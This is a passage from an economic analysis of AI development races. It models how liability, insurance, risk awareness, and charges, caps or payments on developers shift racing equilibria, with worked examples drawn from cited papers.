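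1 + (n − 1)E / (εH).

Here n is the number of firms, E is each firm's expected profit from the race, and H is the expected harm from the product once a firm launches it. The elasticity, ε, is the percentage by which the probability of harm rises when speed rises by 1%. With three firms, E equal to H and an elasticity of 2, the best damages are twice the harm. Damages that only compensate for the harm are too low because a firm that speeds up ignores the profits it takes from its rivals. For a firm with no rivals, the best damages equal the harm.

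Customers in this model pay more for a product if they expect compensation for harm, so firms recover their expected liability through the price. Bystanders hurt by an AI system would not have bought the product, so they would not have paid that higher price. According to Trout's *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), in economic theory liability has a larger role in such cases because market forces do less to encourage care.

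Gan's model suggests how large the effect could be for AI. In the baseline race, each of the three labs counts only a third of the hazard its own speed adds. When each lab counts all of it, the smallest cut in cumulative hazard for which labs accept another month's delay falls from 0.083 to 0.0275. The share of computing power they put into capability research falls from 50% to 3.1%, and the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 33%. By the model's formulas, the race lasts about 37 months instead of 18.

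Reading this as full liability is an interpretation, because Gan does not present it as a liability rule. The extra hazard that each lab counts reflects losses to the labs but not to the public. A catastrophe in the model also destroys every lab's stake, so the lab responsible might have nothing left to pay with. The comparison is between symmetric equilibria of one calibration and doesn't show what would happen at other equilibria. When Gan recalibrates the model to a 25% probability of catastrophe, the research share again falls to 3.1%, and the published figures imply a probability of about 8%.

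Even then, the commercial prize rewards speed. A rule that sets the same research share for all three labs cuts the probability to 6% in the baseline.

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, explains why the prospect of shared ruin may not deter a developer. In the paper's model, two players race to deploy AGI, and if the system is unsafe, both suffer equally no matter who deployed it. A player that expects its rival to deploy if it holds back faces the same ruin either way, so the prospect of ruin does not affect its decision.

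Suppose deployment costs 10 and has a 50% chance of going well, and the loser of the race gets nothing. A player then deploys once the prize is worth more than 20, whether ruin would cost it 100 or 1,000. If the deployer must also pay a liability of 20 when deployment fails, the threshold rises to 40. Liability raises the threshold because only the deployer pays it. Tan finds that the liability must be twice the cost of ruin to each player to make them wait as long as would be best for both.

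### Damages a developer cannot pay

A developer with $10 billion in assets can pay at most $10 billion, so raising damages from $10 billion to $100 billion doesn't change its expected payment or its best speed. If it has a 1% chance of causing the harm, it expects to pay $100 million in either case, although paying the higher damages in full would cost it $1 billion on average. Lawyers call such a developer judgment-proof. The theorem still holds, but the fastest and slowest equilibria stay the same.

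Higher damages can even encourage speed if a developer spends its assets on going faster. Trout describes the economist Randolph Beard's argument that limited assets make precautions cheaper, because some of the money would otherwise have gone to victims. The same applies to money spent on speed. Suppose the developer with $10 billion has a 10% chance of causing harm at any speed, and considers spending $1 billion on electricity for faster research. If damages are $5 billion, the spending doesn't change what it would pay. If damages are $100 billion, it would lose everything it had left, so spending $1 billion now reduces its expected payment by $100 million. This saving is small when harm is unlikely.

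Compulsory insurance is the standard remedy. An insurer that adjusts its premium to the risk in effect collects the expected damages in advance. Insurance has to be compulsory because a developer has no reason to insure itself against damages it would never pay. The premium slows the race only if it rises with speed, because a flat premium, like a flat licence fee, doesn't change any developer's marginal return from going faster.

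Trout, who works for an AI insurer, cites studies of environmental accidents which found that judgment-proof firms take less care and that compulsory insurance can improve outcomes. But Trout estimates that commercial insurers would cover at most about $20 billion for one company. For the developer with $10 billion, such a policy would triple what victims could collect but still leave $70 billion of a $100 billion harm unpaid. Using 2025 figures, Trout expected Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon to be able to pay $20 billion themselves. Smaller AI companies probably could not, and OpenAI's and Anthropic's ability to pay depended on whether investors would put in more money.

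### Catastrophes after which nobody can sue

The legal scholar Gabriel Weil argues that most of the expected harm from AI lies in catastrophes too large to compensate. No court would hear a case after human extinction, and a smaller disaster could still bankrupt everyone responsible. *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* proposes that courts award punitive damages after near misses, which are smaller accidents with a similar cause, so that developers pay for this risk before a catastrophe happens.

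Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer at full speed has a 1% chance of a near miss that does $1 billion of harm, and a 0.01% chance of a catastrophe that does $1,000 billion. The expected harm is $10 million from the near miss and $100 million from the catastrophe, but ordinary damages would cost the developer only the $10 million. Adding $10 billion of punitive damages to each near miss raises its expected payment to $110 million, the total expected harm. The award after a near miss would be $11 billion, more than the developer with $10 billion could pay.

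The proposal depends on near misses happening. Weil (2024), in *The limits of liability*, accepts that it would fail for dangers that give no warning. Under the sign test, faster development must also make near misses more likely. If a fast race left less time for them to occur, punitive damages would reward speed.

Developers might also learn to prevent near misses without making a catastrophe less likely. Weil replies, in the discussion of *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk* (a summary of the proposal), that punitive damages should depend on how closely the two risks are linked. A developer would pay more if the precautions that could have prevented the accident would also have reduced the risk of catastrophe. The summary also proposes compulsory insurance, with more coverage required for systems with more dangerous capabilities. A developer could not train such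 a system until an insurer agreed to cover it, even if nothing had yet gone wrong.

Tan's solution is to make a developer hand over capital before deployment and forfeit it if it deploys without an independent safety certificate, whether or not harm follows. Tan concedes that nobody could post twice the cost of global ruin, and that a developer might accept the loss to win. Smaller amounts would still raise the threshold for deployment.

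### Harm with several possible causes

If victims cannot show whose system harmed them, a court might reject every claim, and liability would then have no effect on speed. Or the court might divide the damages equally among the developers. With two developers, one that speeds up would then pay only half of the expected damages it adds, so the effective charge in the running example falls from 0.048 to 0.024. With more developers, each pays a smaller fraction of the damages it adds.

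Dividing damages in proportion to speed would restore the full charge in this example. Total expected damages are 0.048(s_i + s_j). Developer i's share is s_i/(s_i + s_j), so it expects to pay 0.048s_i. The court would need to measure each developer's speed, which is harder than counting the defendants.

Some contributions to a race are too indirect for any lawsuit. For example, Weil describes a leading developer that publishes details of its model, which helps slower rivals catch up. Other leading developers may then hurry and take less care, but Weil thinks it would be neither feasible nor appropriate to hold the first developer liable for any resulting harm.

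### Negligence and industry custom

Under a negligence rule, a developer pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. According to the summary of Weil's proposal, US courts do not treat not building a system as a form of reasonable care. A developer that takes the expected precautions can therefore go faster without increasing its liability, unless the precautions take time.

Whether a company acted reasonably often depends on what other companies do. Parchomovsky and Stein argue in *Torts and innovation* (2008) that courts' reliance on custom penalises innovators and favours firms that copy conventional technology. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) describes emerging AI industry standards for risk analysis, outside audits and red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. A developer could cite compliance with such standards in its defence.

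If rivals shorten their safety tests to release models sooner, shorter tests become customary. This lowers each developer's legal risk from shortening its own tests, which strengthens the complementarity between their speeds. Suppose the chance that a court finds developer i negligent after an accident is 1 − s_j, where s_j is its rival's speed. Developer i's expected payment is then 0.048s_i(1 − s_j), which adds 0.048 to the cross-derivative of its payoff with respect to the two speeds.

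The table compares this rule with others in the running example. The slowest equilibrium is 0 in every row.

| Liability rule | Expected payment by developer i | Middle equilibrium | Fastest equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| No liability | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Each developer pays for all the harm it causes | 0.048s_i | 0.6 | 0.942 |
| Each developer's assets cover half the damages | 0.024s_i | 0.548 | 0.974 |
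| Developers split all damages equally | 0.024(s_i + s_j) | 0.548 | 0.974 |
| Negligence, with care judged by custom | 0.048s_i(1 − s_j) | 0.544 | 1 |

Under the custom-based rule, no level of damages moves the fastest equilibrium, because when both developers are at full speed, each one's conduct is customary and neither pays anything. The rule still raises the tipping point, because a developer with a slower rival faces some liability.

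A sharper standard could keep developers at their existing speed. Suppose a developer pays for the harm it causes only if it is faster than its rival. With the same damages, every common speed from 0.5 to 1 is then an equilibrium, because neither developer will exceed the other's speed and become liable. This rule also violates increasing differences, so the theorem doesn't apply to it.

Courts could avoid this dependence on rivals by asking whether a precaution would have cost less than the harm it could be expected to prevent. Strict liability goes further and makes developers pay for harm however careful they were, as in the second row of the table. US courts already apply it to abnormally dangerous activities, and Weil argues that they could treat training unpredictable AI systems as one. The usual rules for defective products may not be strict enough. According to *Law Proofing the Future*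 (2026), they have moved towards negligence for design defects, and a victim must show that a reasonable alternative design existed.

Critics doubt that courts should have this role. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) objects that judges and juries without AI expertise would write the first important standards, at a time when every month matters in competition with China. Other critics, including Markus Anderljung, see liability as a stopgap until regulators take over. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) replies that liability directly addresses the main problem, which is that developers impose risks on other people.

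### US law in late 2026

US developers face mainly ordinary negligence and product liability law. California, New York and Illinois have passed frontier AI laws, but AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes them as covering transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Published safety frameworks could still influence liability by showing courts what is customary.

Several federal proposals would change the expected payment more directly. The CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, as Wu (2026) reported in October in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*. A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would make both the developers and the operators of AI agents liable for hacking, according to Graham (2026) in *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*. Making both liable could help victims who cannot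 tell which was at fault.

Senate negotiators also want to give AI companies a legal duty of care, Stan (2026) reported in September in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. If courts judged that duty by industry custom, it could leave the fastest equilibrium unchanged. More proposals are likely, since Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November and are preparing bills on company liability, according to EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026).

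A strict national law could also push development abroad. Weil warns that victims may struggle to collect damages from a foreign developer with few assets in the victims' country, and suggests treaties under which countries enforce one another's judgments. The theorem covers a law that binds only some developers, but it assumes those developers cannot escape the law by moving.

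## Risk awareness

The theorem covers evidence of danger as well as taxes, subsidies and liability, because a developer's best response depends on the payoffs it expects, and such evidence changes those payoffs. If evidence from safety tests or accidents lowers every developer's expected marginal return to speed, neither the fastest nor the slowest equilibrium can become faster. But some evidence of danger leaves that return unchanged, and some raises it.

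### Danger from a rival's speed

In the running example, each unit of a rival's speed causes 2 units of harm to a developer. If new research convinces both developers that the true figure is 3, only the last term of each developer's payoff changes. That term does not depend on the developer's own speed, so best responses stay the same, and the equilibria without a charge remain at 0, 0.5 and 1. Two developers at full speed now expect a payoff of −2.5 each instead of −1.5, but neither has any more reason to slow down.

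In *Flows and Decompositions of Games*, Candogan, Menache and colleagues (2010) call this kind of term the nonstrategic component of a game, meaning the part of a player's payoff that depends only on what the others do. They show that in games with finitely many actions, it has no effect on the equilibria but a large effect on how good those equilibria are for the players. *Simple Characterizations of Potential Games and Zero-sum Games* (2016) also shows that such terms leave the equilibria unchanged, in a setting that allows continuous actions such as speeds. If a rival's speed did no harm in the running example, each developer would earn 0.5 at the fastest equilibrium and 0 at the slowest. Both would then prefer the fast one, but their best responses would be the same as when that harm makes them prefer the slow one.

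Awareness of this harm might lead both developers to lobby harder for a binding agreement to stop, because it raises each one's gain from such an agreement, starting from full speed, from 1.5 to 2.5. Awareness of the danger from a developer's own speed has a different effect, because that danger acts like a charge on speed.

### The build-or-pause game

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an August 2026 post by a philosophy teacher, analyses a race in which each of two sides either builds superintelligence or pauses. If neither builds, both get 0. If only one builds, it loses control of its system with probability q, in which case both sides get D, the payoff from doom. Otherwise the builder gets W for winning and the other side gets L for losing. If both build, each is equally likely to finish first, and only the system finished first affects the outcome.

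Against a pausing rival, a side that builds gains

(1 − q)W + qD.

Against a building rival, it gets (1 − q)(W + L)/2 + qD if it builds and (1 − q)L + qD if it pauses. The qD terms cancel, so the gain from building is

(1 − q)(W − L)/2.

The post assumes that losing is as bad as winning is good, so L = −W. If doom is nine times as bad as losing, so that D = −9W, the gain from building is (1 − 10q)W if the rival pauses and (1 − q)W if the rival builds. The second gain exceeds the first by 9qW, which is never negative, so the two sides' decisions to build are complements. Both gains fall as q rises.

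| Probability of doom, q | Gain from building if the rival pauses | Gain from building if the rival builds | Equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | W | W | Both build |
| 5% | 0.5W | 0.95W | Both build |
| 10% | 0 | 0.9W | Both pause, or both build |
| 20% | −W | 0.8W | Both pause, or both build |
| 50% | −4W | 0.5W | Both pause, or both build |
| 99% | −8.9W | 0.01W | Both pause, or both build |

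The theorem's conditions hold with building as the higher action and −q as the parameter, so a higher q cannot make either extreme equilibrium faster. When q is below 10%, both sides build in the only equilibrium. At 10%, pausing together also becomes an equilibrium, so the slowest equilibrium drops from building to pausing. Building together remains an equilibrium at every q below 100%. Greater awareness of risk therefore lowers the slowest equilibrium but not the fastest. Which of the two the sides would then choose is a separate problem.

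The fast equilibrium survives because a side that pauses alone is still exposed to its rival's system. The side gives up its chance of winning without reducing the risk of doom at all.

In general, pausing together becomes an equilibrium when q reaches W/(W − D). This threshold is 50% if doom is as bad as winning is good, and 1% if doom is 99 times as bad. It doesn't depend on L, because nobody loses the race if both sides pause. The post uses this to answer the writer Hunter Ash, who argued that deterrence fails unless the probability of doom is "well north of 50%", since a side that holds back could be left helpless.

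The ratio of doom to victory is the weak point in that answer. A commenter on the post pointed out that a leader who expects superintelligence to cure ageing may value winning very highly, which would raise the threshold towards 50% or beyond.

Setting L, the value of losing, to 0 instead of −W would not move the 10% threshold at which the equilibria change. When q is below about 5.3%, a rival's decision to build would then slightly reduce the gain from building, so the decisions would be substitutes. But building would still be worthwhile there whatever the rival did, and the weaker single-crossing condition would hold at every q.

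According to the post, Amodei and Musk have both put the probability of an AI takeover at 10% or more. If they also think doom is at least nine times as bad as winning is good, the slow equilibrium already exists in the game between them. Persuading both that the risk is 50% would then change neither the fastest nor the slowest equilibrium.

Persuading only one side may achieve nothing either. Suppose one side puts q at 20% and the other at 5%. The second side builds regardless of what the first does. The first would pause if the second did, but it knows the second will build, so it builds too. The theorem still holds, since neither the fastest nor the slowest equilibrium has become faster, but the slow equilibrium appears only once both estimates reach 10%.

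Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) draw a similar lesson from a two-country model in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*. Each country chooses a baseline pace or an accelerated one. The first to reach AGI gets A and the other gets B. If only one accelerates, the other comes first with probability x, which is below one half. If either accelerates, both lose c because of the extra danger.

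If its rival stays at baseline speed, a country gains (0.5 − x)(A − B) − c by accelerating. If the rival accelerates, the country gains (0.5 − x)(A − B) by accelerating too, because it loses c either way. If A − B is 10 and x is 0.3, mutual restraint becomes an equilibrium once c exceeds 2, while mutual acceleration is an equilibrium at any c. Abraham and colleagues therefore stress that the United States and China would need a shared assessment of the risk and ways to verify each other's restraint.

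Profits earned before AGI arrives can raise the cost needed for a slow equilibrium. In a version with many rounds, the countries earn returns in each round until AGI arrives. Suppose AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in any round, and accelerating alone earns an extra 1 in each round without it. If each country sticks to one pace throughout, the cost needed rises from 2 to 11, because awareness of a distant catastrophe must also outweigh the extra profit from an average of nine rounds before AGI arrives.

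### The size of a disaster and its probability

This cancellation goes furthest in Tan's model of a race to deploy AGI, where the prospect of shared ruin doesn't deter players from deploying. They deploy once the prize exceeds the cost of deployment divided by π, the probability that the system is safe. In the earlier example, with a cost of 10 and a 50% chance of safety, that threshold is 20 regardless of the loss from ruin. But if each player would lose 100 from ruin, deployment has a positive expected payoff only when the prize exceeds 120. Tan calls the range between the two thresholds the "suicide region", because players in it deploy despite expecting to lose by it. Raising the loss from ruin to 1,000 doesn't change when players deploy, but it increases their expected losses and extends the region to 1,020.

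This is the same cancellation as in the build-or-pause game when the rival builds. Tan reaches a bleaker conclusion by treating the rival's acceleration as given. Tan notes that Abraham and colleagues study the choice before a race begins, when both sides can still hold back. In this report's terms, Tan examines what sustains a fast equilibrium but leaves out the comparison that could create a slow one.

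The probability of disaster does not cancel, because a system that fails earns no prize. A player that lowers its estimate of π from 50% to 25% therefore needs a prize of 40 instead of 20. In the build-or-pause game, the corresponding term 1 − q reduces the gain from building, even when the rival builds. Evidence that systems are hard to control should therefore discourage deployment more than evidence that losing control would be terrible.

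That distinction weakens Tan's prediction about "warning shots", which are serious but survivable AI disasters. Tan expects that they won't slow the race by themselves, because players would raise their estimate of D, and D cancels. But an accident would probably also lower players' confidence that the next system will be safe. If it halved π, it would double the prize needed to justify deployment. Even that might not stop a race for a very large prize.

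Awareness can also speed up a race if each player thinks it is the more careful one. Suppose a player believes that its own system has a 50% chance of being safe and its rival's only 45%. Deploying first then seems to reduce the risk of ruin by five percentage points. If ruin costs 100, that reduction is worth 5, and the prize needed to justify deploying falls from 20 to 10. If the player learns that ruin would cost 150, the prize needed falls to 5. The marginal return to deploying rises with D, which reverses the theorem's prediction. Tan sees this reasoning in public statements by the heads of Anthropic, xAI and OpenAI, who have each presented their company as a safeguard against less trustworthy rivals.

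A message that AI is dangerous could therefore give developers who believe it more reason to wait if they apply it to their own systems, but more reason to hurry if they apply it mainly to their rivals.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* tested whether participants react mainly to the level of risk, their own attitude to risk, or their position in the race. Unsafe choices paid more immediately and moved participants ahead faster, but raised their own chance of a setback if they won or tied. The main finding was that falling behind drove participants to make unsafe choices. The setback affected only the participant who risked it, so it was the kind of danger that should work like a charge. A warning may therefore have less influence on a developer that is behind. The experiment did not test a disaster that would also hit the other players.

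### When a second system adds danger

The build-or-pause game assumes that a losing system can do no harm, because the winner's system takes control or prevents the losing system from being finished. If a losing system can also cause doom, a player who pauses alone reduces the risk, and risk awareness can remove the fast equilibrium.

Suppose each system goes wrong independently with probability q, and a losing system that has gone wrong still causes doom with probability k. A side that builds alongside its rival now adds a further chance of doom, kq(1 − q), which is the chance that the winner's system is safe and the loser's is not contained. With L = −W and D = −9W, its gain from building becomes

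(1 − q)(1 − 9kq)W.

Building together is then an equilibrium only up to q = 1/(9k), unless doom is certain. If a losing system is as dangerous as a winning one (k = 1), that limit is about 11%. Below 10% both sides build, from 10% to 11% there are two equilibria, and above 11% both pause. The limit rises to 22% if k is 0.5 and to 56% if k is 0.2. If k is one ninth or less, building together is an equilibrium at every q, as in the original game.

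Decisions to build are still complements, but the gain from building when the rival also builds no longer always falls as q rises. When k = 1, this gain falls until q is about 56%. It then rises towards zero, because the rival's system would probably cause doom anyway and a second one makes little difference. The gain stays negative as it rises, so the fast equilibrium doesn't return.

Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, isolates the same issue in a simpler game. Two players decide whether to start recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design better successors. A player that starts it gains 1 but causes expected damage r to each player.

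If damage is additive, two processes do 2r of damage to each player. The gain from starting is then 1 − r whatever the rival does, so the players' decisions are neither complements nor substitutes. When r rises past 1, the only equilibrium switches from both starting to neither starting, so the fastest and slowest equilibria move together. At r = 0.75 the game is a prisoner's dilemma, and at r = 1.5 neither player would start even if the other did.

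If the damage doesn't add up at all, two processes are no worse than one, so a player whose rival has already started gains the full 1 by joining in, however large r is. Awareness that r is 1.5 creates an equilibrium in which neither player starts, but it doesn't remove the equilibrium in which both start. Conitzer compares this to two neighbours in a duplex that may be extremely flammable. If one lights candles, the whole building is at risk, so the other might as well enjoy candles too.

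Conitzer thinks the truth probably lies between these cases. If a second process adds half as much damage as the first, the slow equilibrium appears at r = 1 and the fast one disappears at r = 2. How much a second process adds depends on why systems fail. If developers make independent mistakes, each adds to the total danger and can reduce it by stopping. But if their methods all share a hidden flaw, a second system adds little, and the fast equilibrium may remain even if they all fully agree about the danger.

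### Firms that respond to each other over time

Developers can also change course when they see what a rival is doing. Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* (2026) studies two firms that can stop permanently. When the risk of disaster is high relative to profits, each prefers to stop if and only if its rival stops. Their September paper, *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, lets firms pause and resume, and gives the exact hazard levels at which the equilibria change.

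In that model, a firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's, where α is larger than β. Safety advances at speed g, on a scale where the firms' top speed is 1. Fudenberg and Koh summarise the danger of racing by an effective hazard, the constant hazard that would make a race starting at the safety level worth as much to the firms as it is under the actual hazard. Racing and pacing are both equilibria in the middle range, where the effective hazard is between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α. Below this range only racing is an equilibrium, and above it only pacing is.

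Both cutoffs come from comparing the hazard with lost growth. If two level firms race instead of keeping pace with safety, each firm's profit grows faster by (1 − g)(α − β). If the hazard is below this amount, both firms do better by racing together. A firm that slows down alone loses (1 − g)α of growth, because its rival's speed hurts it either way. This loss is larger, so only a higher hazard justifies slowing down alone.

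With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. The table gives each firm's payoff per unit of initial profit when both start at the safety level, with a discount rate of 3:

| Effective hazard | Payoff if both race | Payoff if both pace | Which are equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.417 | 0.400 | Racing |
| 0.6 | 0.385 | 0.400 | Racing and pacing |
| 0.9 | 0.345 | 0.400 | Racing and pacing |
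| 1.1 | 0.323 | 0.400 | Pacing |

Suppose two firms are racing and new evidence raises their estimate of the hazard from 0.6 to 0.9. Racing is now worth about 10% less to each, but it is still the best response to a rival that always races, so both can keep racing. Firms that were pacing can also keep pacing. A smaller increase, from 0.9 to 1.1, would matter more because it would cross the upper cutoff and end the racing equilibrium.

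The firms in this model count only their own lost profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to support if firms also counted the harm to society. Making a company care about that harm could slow a race even if the company's estimate of the hazard stayed the same.

Faster safety progress lowers both cutoffs, because firms that keep pace with safety give up less growth. With a constant hazard of 0.6, both equilibria exist when g is 0.5. Raising g to 0.8 lowers the cutoffs to 0.2 and 0.4 and eliminates the racing equilibrium. Lowering g to 0.2 instead raises the cutoffs to 0.8 and 1.6 and leaves racing as the only equilibrium.

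When hazard grows with the distance between capability and safety, faster safety progress also makes racing less dangerous. In the example with an effective hazard of 0.9, where hazard is proportional to that distance, raising g from 0.5 to 0.9 cuts the effective hazard to about 0.26, by the model's formulas. But the cutoffs fall even further, to 0.1 and 0.2, so racing is no longer an equilibrium. Fudenberg and Koh prove that the fall in the cutoffs always matters at least as much as the fall in hazard, as long as hazard does not rise ever more steeply with distance.

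These results do not follow from the theorem on supermodular games, which compares equilibria in which each developer takes the others' actions as fixed. Here, a firm chooses a plan that depends on how its rival behaves. At a constant hazard of 0.9, a firm would earn 0.417 by racing and 0.400 by pacing against a rival that kept pacing whatever happened, so it would race. Pacing is still an equilibrium at this hazard because the rival would respond if the firm raced. Fudenberg and Koh therefore had to prove separately that a higher hazard favours pacing, although this is in line with the theorem's prediction.

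In an extension of the model, firms' new capabilities stay hidden for a fixed time before release, so a firm can race in secret and build up a lead before rivals can respond. In the middle range of hazards, pacing is then an equilibrium only if the delay is short enough. With a constant hazard, the same parameters, and a racing firm adding one unit of capability per unit of time, the model's formulas give the longest delay that sustains pacing as about 0.09 units of time for a hazard of 0.6 and 0.61 for a hazard of 0.9. Raising the hazard from 0.6 to 0.9 changed nothing for firms with full information, but here it lets pacing survive a delay about seven times as long. Racing together remains an equilibrium however long the delay. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators who track a company's internal systems could shorten the delay.

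## When a policy removes the fastest equilibrium

In the running example, a charge of 0.048 on each developer slows the fastest equilibrium from 1 to 0.942. Doubling the charge to 0.096 slows it to 0.800. Raising the charge by another 0.001, to 0.097, removes the fast equilibrium instead of slowing it further, leaving 0 as the only equilibrium.

### Where the threshold lies

At any equilibrium above 0, both developers go at the same speed, s, and s = φ(s) − t. Substituting φ(s) = 3s² − 2s³ and rearranging gives

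s(1 − s)(2s − 1) = t.

The left side is the charge that would make s an equilibrium. It equals 0 at a speed of 0.5, rises to a peak, and falls back to 0 at full speed. Any positive charge below the peak matches two speeds, the middle equilibrium to the left of the peak and the fastest equilibrium to the right.

Between 0.5 and 1, the left side peaks where its derivative, 6s − 6s² − 1, equals zero. This happens at s = 1/2 + √3/6, or about 0.789, where the charge is 1/(6√3), or about 0.0962. The middle and fastest equilibria meet at that charge, and neither exists above it.

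| Charge on each developer | Middle equilibrium | Fastest equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.048 | 0.6 | 0.942 |
| 0.08 | 0.686 | 0.881 |
| 0.09 | 0.726 | 0.847 |
| 0.096 | 0.777 | 0.800 |
| 0.097 | None | 0 |

The theorem gives the direction of these changes but not their size, so it allows both the gradual decline and the jump. A similar jump occurs in Fudenberg and Koh's model when a small rise in hazard past the upper cutoff ends the racing equilibrium.

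A trial of a small charge is therefore a poor guide to the effect of a larger one. A charge of 0.1 would reduce speed to 0, but a government that saw speed fall by 0.058 after a charge of 0.048 might expect a speed of about 0.88.

The slowdown can also take a long time when the charge is just above the threshold. With a charge of 0.097 and both developers starting at full speed, best-response dynamics take more than 80 rounds to reach 0, and the developers spend about 60 of those rounds between 0.83 and 0.75. A government watching them could easily conclude that the policy had stopped working.

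### Temporary policies

Once the developers have slowed to 0, they stay there even if the charge is removed, because 0 is also an equilibrium without it. Forcing them to speed up again would take a subsidy of more than 0.0962 per unit of speed. A temporary charge can therefore have a permanent effect if it lasts long enough to slow the developers below the tipping point.

Suppose a government imposes a charge of 0.15 when both developers are at full speed. Their speeds in the following rounds are

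1 → 0.85 → 0.789 → 0.735 → 0.677 → 0.605 → 0.505 → 0.357.

Without a charge, the tipping point is 0.5. If the government lifts the charge after six rounds, the developers are at 0.505 and speed up again. The recovery is slow at first (0.507, 0.510, 0.515), but after 12 rounds they are above 0.9 and heading for 1. If the government waits for a seventh round, the developers are at 0.357 and continue down to 0.

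A government that keeps a small charge in place needs the large one for less time. With a permanent charge of 0.048, the tipping point is 0.6, so the government can cut the charge from 0.15 to 0.048 after six rounds and the race will still slow to 0.

A higher charge works faster and can cost the developers less. At a charge of 0.3, speeds fall to 0.7 and then 0.484, so two rounds are enough. Each developer pays about 0.36 in total, compared with 0.68 over seven rounds at a charge of 0.15.

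When developers watch different rivals, a temporary restriction on one of them may be enough, if it is the right one. In Neary's network of six developers, each goes fast if more than 60% of the rivals it watches are fast. Suppose all six are fast and a government holds one of them slow until the others have responded:

- Holding developer 2 slows all six. Developers 3, 4 and 6 watch it and slow down, and developers 1 and 5 follow. When the government releases developer 2, it sees only slow rivals and stays slow.
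- Holding developer 3 changes nothing, because only developer 2 watches it, and two of developer 2's three rivals are still fast. Developer 3 speeds up again on release.
- Holding any of the others leaves two developers slow for good, either 1 and 6 or 4 and 5.

A temporary policy can fail if the government announces its end date. Each developer might then expect its rival to return to full speed on that day, and both would do so, no matter how much they had slowed.

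### Charging or capping one developer

In the running example, a government can remove the fast equilibrium by acting on only one of the two developers. With a charge of t on developer 1 alone, s₁ = φ(s₂) − t and s₂ = φ(s₁). A fast equilibrium therefore exists only if some speed s₁ satisfies

φ(φ(s₁)) − s₁ = t.

The left side is never more than about 0.185, so a charge above that leaves only the equilibrium at 0. This limit is slightly less than the two charges of 0.0962 combined. Just before the fast equilibrium disappears, developer 1 is at 0.736 and developer 2 is at 0.827.

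A cap on speed has a different threshold. Although it limits a developer's choices instead of changing its payoff, it also cannot raise the fastest or slowest equilibrium, because it can only lower best responses. If a government caps developer 1 at 0.6, developer 2's best response is 0.648. Developer 1 would respond with 0.716 if it could, so it stays at the cap. If the cap is 0.49, developer 2 chooses 0.485. Developer 1 then prefers a speed below its cap, developer 2 slows further in response, and both end at 0.

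| Policy | Fastest equilibrium (developer 1, developer 2) |
|---|---|
| Charge of 0.09 on each | 0.847, 0.847 |
| Charge of 0.10 on each | 0, 0 |
| Charge of 0.18 on developer 1 only | 0.773, 0.868 |
| Charge of 0.19 on developer 1 only | 0, 0 |
| Cap of 0.6 on each | 0.6, 0.6 |
| Cap of 0.6 on developer 1 only | 0.6, 0.648 |
| Cap of 0.49 on developer 1 only | 0, 0 |

A cap below 0.5 can also be temporary. Once developer 2 has responded to it, both developers are below the tipping point, and the government can lift the cap. A cap of 0.6 has to stay in place, because without it both would return to full speed.

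The choice between a charge and a cap should depend on what the government knows about the race. If the reward for speed and its cost both doubled, the charge needed would double too, while any cap below 0.5 would still work. But if only the reward rose, by 0.05 per unit of speed, the tipping point would fall to about 0.395, and a cap of 0.49 would no longer be low enough.

### Paying developers unequally

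Economists have studied a similar problem in which a buyer, employer or government pays people to join something that is more attractive when others join. Modest payments can make full participation an equilibrium while leaving another in which nobody participates. The payer wants to remove the bad equilibrium as cheaply as possible.

*Contracting for Coordination* (Halac 2024) gives an example that can be read as an AI race between two developers. Pausing costs each developer 1 if the other also pauses and 2 if it does not. If the government pays each developer 1 plus a tiny bonus to pause, both pausing is an equilibrium. Both racing is also an equilibrium, because a developer that pauses while its rival races loses almost 1. If the government instead pays one developer 2 plus the bonus, that developer pauses whatever its rival does. The other knows this, so 1 plus the bonus is enough to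 make it pause too. The total payment rises from about 2 to about 3, and both pausing becomes the only equilibrium.

With more developers, the government can use a scheme economists call "divide and conquer". It ranks the developers and pays each enough to cover the cost of pausing when only those ranked before it pause. Suppose pausing costs a developer 3 if it is alone, 2 if one other pauses and 1 if two others do. Three developers then receive 3, 2 and 1, or 6 in total. Paying each of them 1, or 3 in total, would make a joint pause an equilibrium, but everyone racing would remain one too. The larger payments are needed only when the developers' choices are strategic complements, as here, where pausing costs each developer less when others pause. If pausing instead cost less when rivals raced, the lower payments would be enough.

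In the running example, the government can achieve the same effect as the cap by paying one developer to stay at or below 0.49, without paying for a full pause. If its rival is at full speed, a developer loses only 0.13 by going at 0.49 instead of 1, so a payment slightly above 0.13 is enough. The other developer then slows down without any payment. Offering the same deal to both would cost twice as much.

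Bernstein and Winter (2010), in *Contracting with Heterogeneous Externalities*, show that when two participants affect each other differently, the larger payment should go to the one whose participation matters more to the other. Suppose pausing costs each developer 10, but developer 1 gains 6 if developer 2 also pauses, and developer 2 gains 2 if developer 1 also pauses. Paying developer 2 the full 10 and developer 1 the remaining 4 costs the government 14. Paying developer 1 the full 10 and developer 2 the remaining 8 costs 18. If each gained 4 instead, the total would be 16 either way, so the imbalance saves the government 2.

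Bernstein and Winter cite evidence of the same pattern in shopping malls, where large stores attract customers for the small ones. The large stores occupy over 58% of the leasable space but pay only 10% of the rent.

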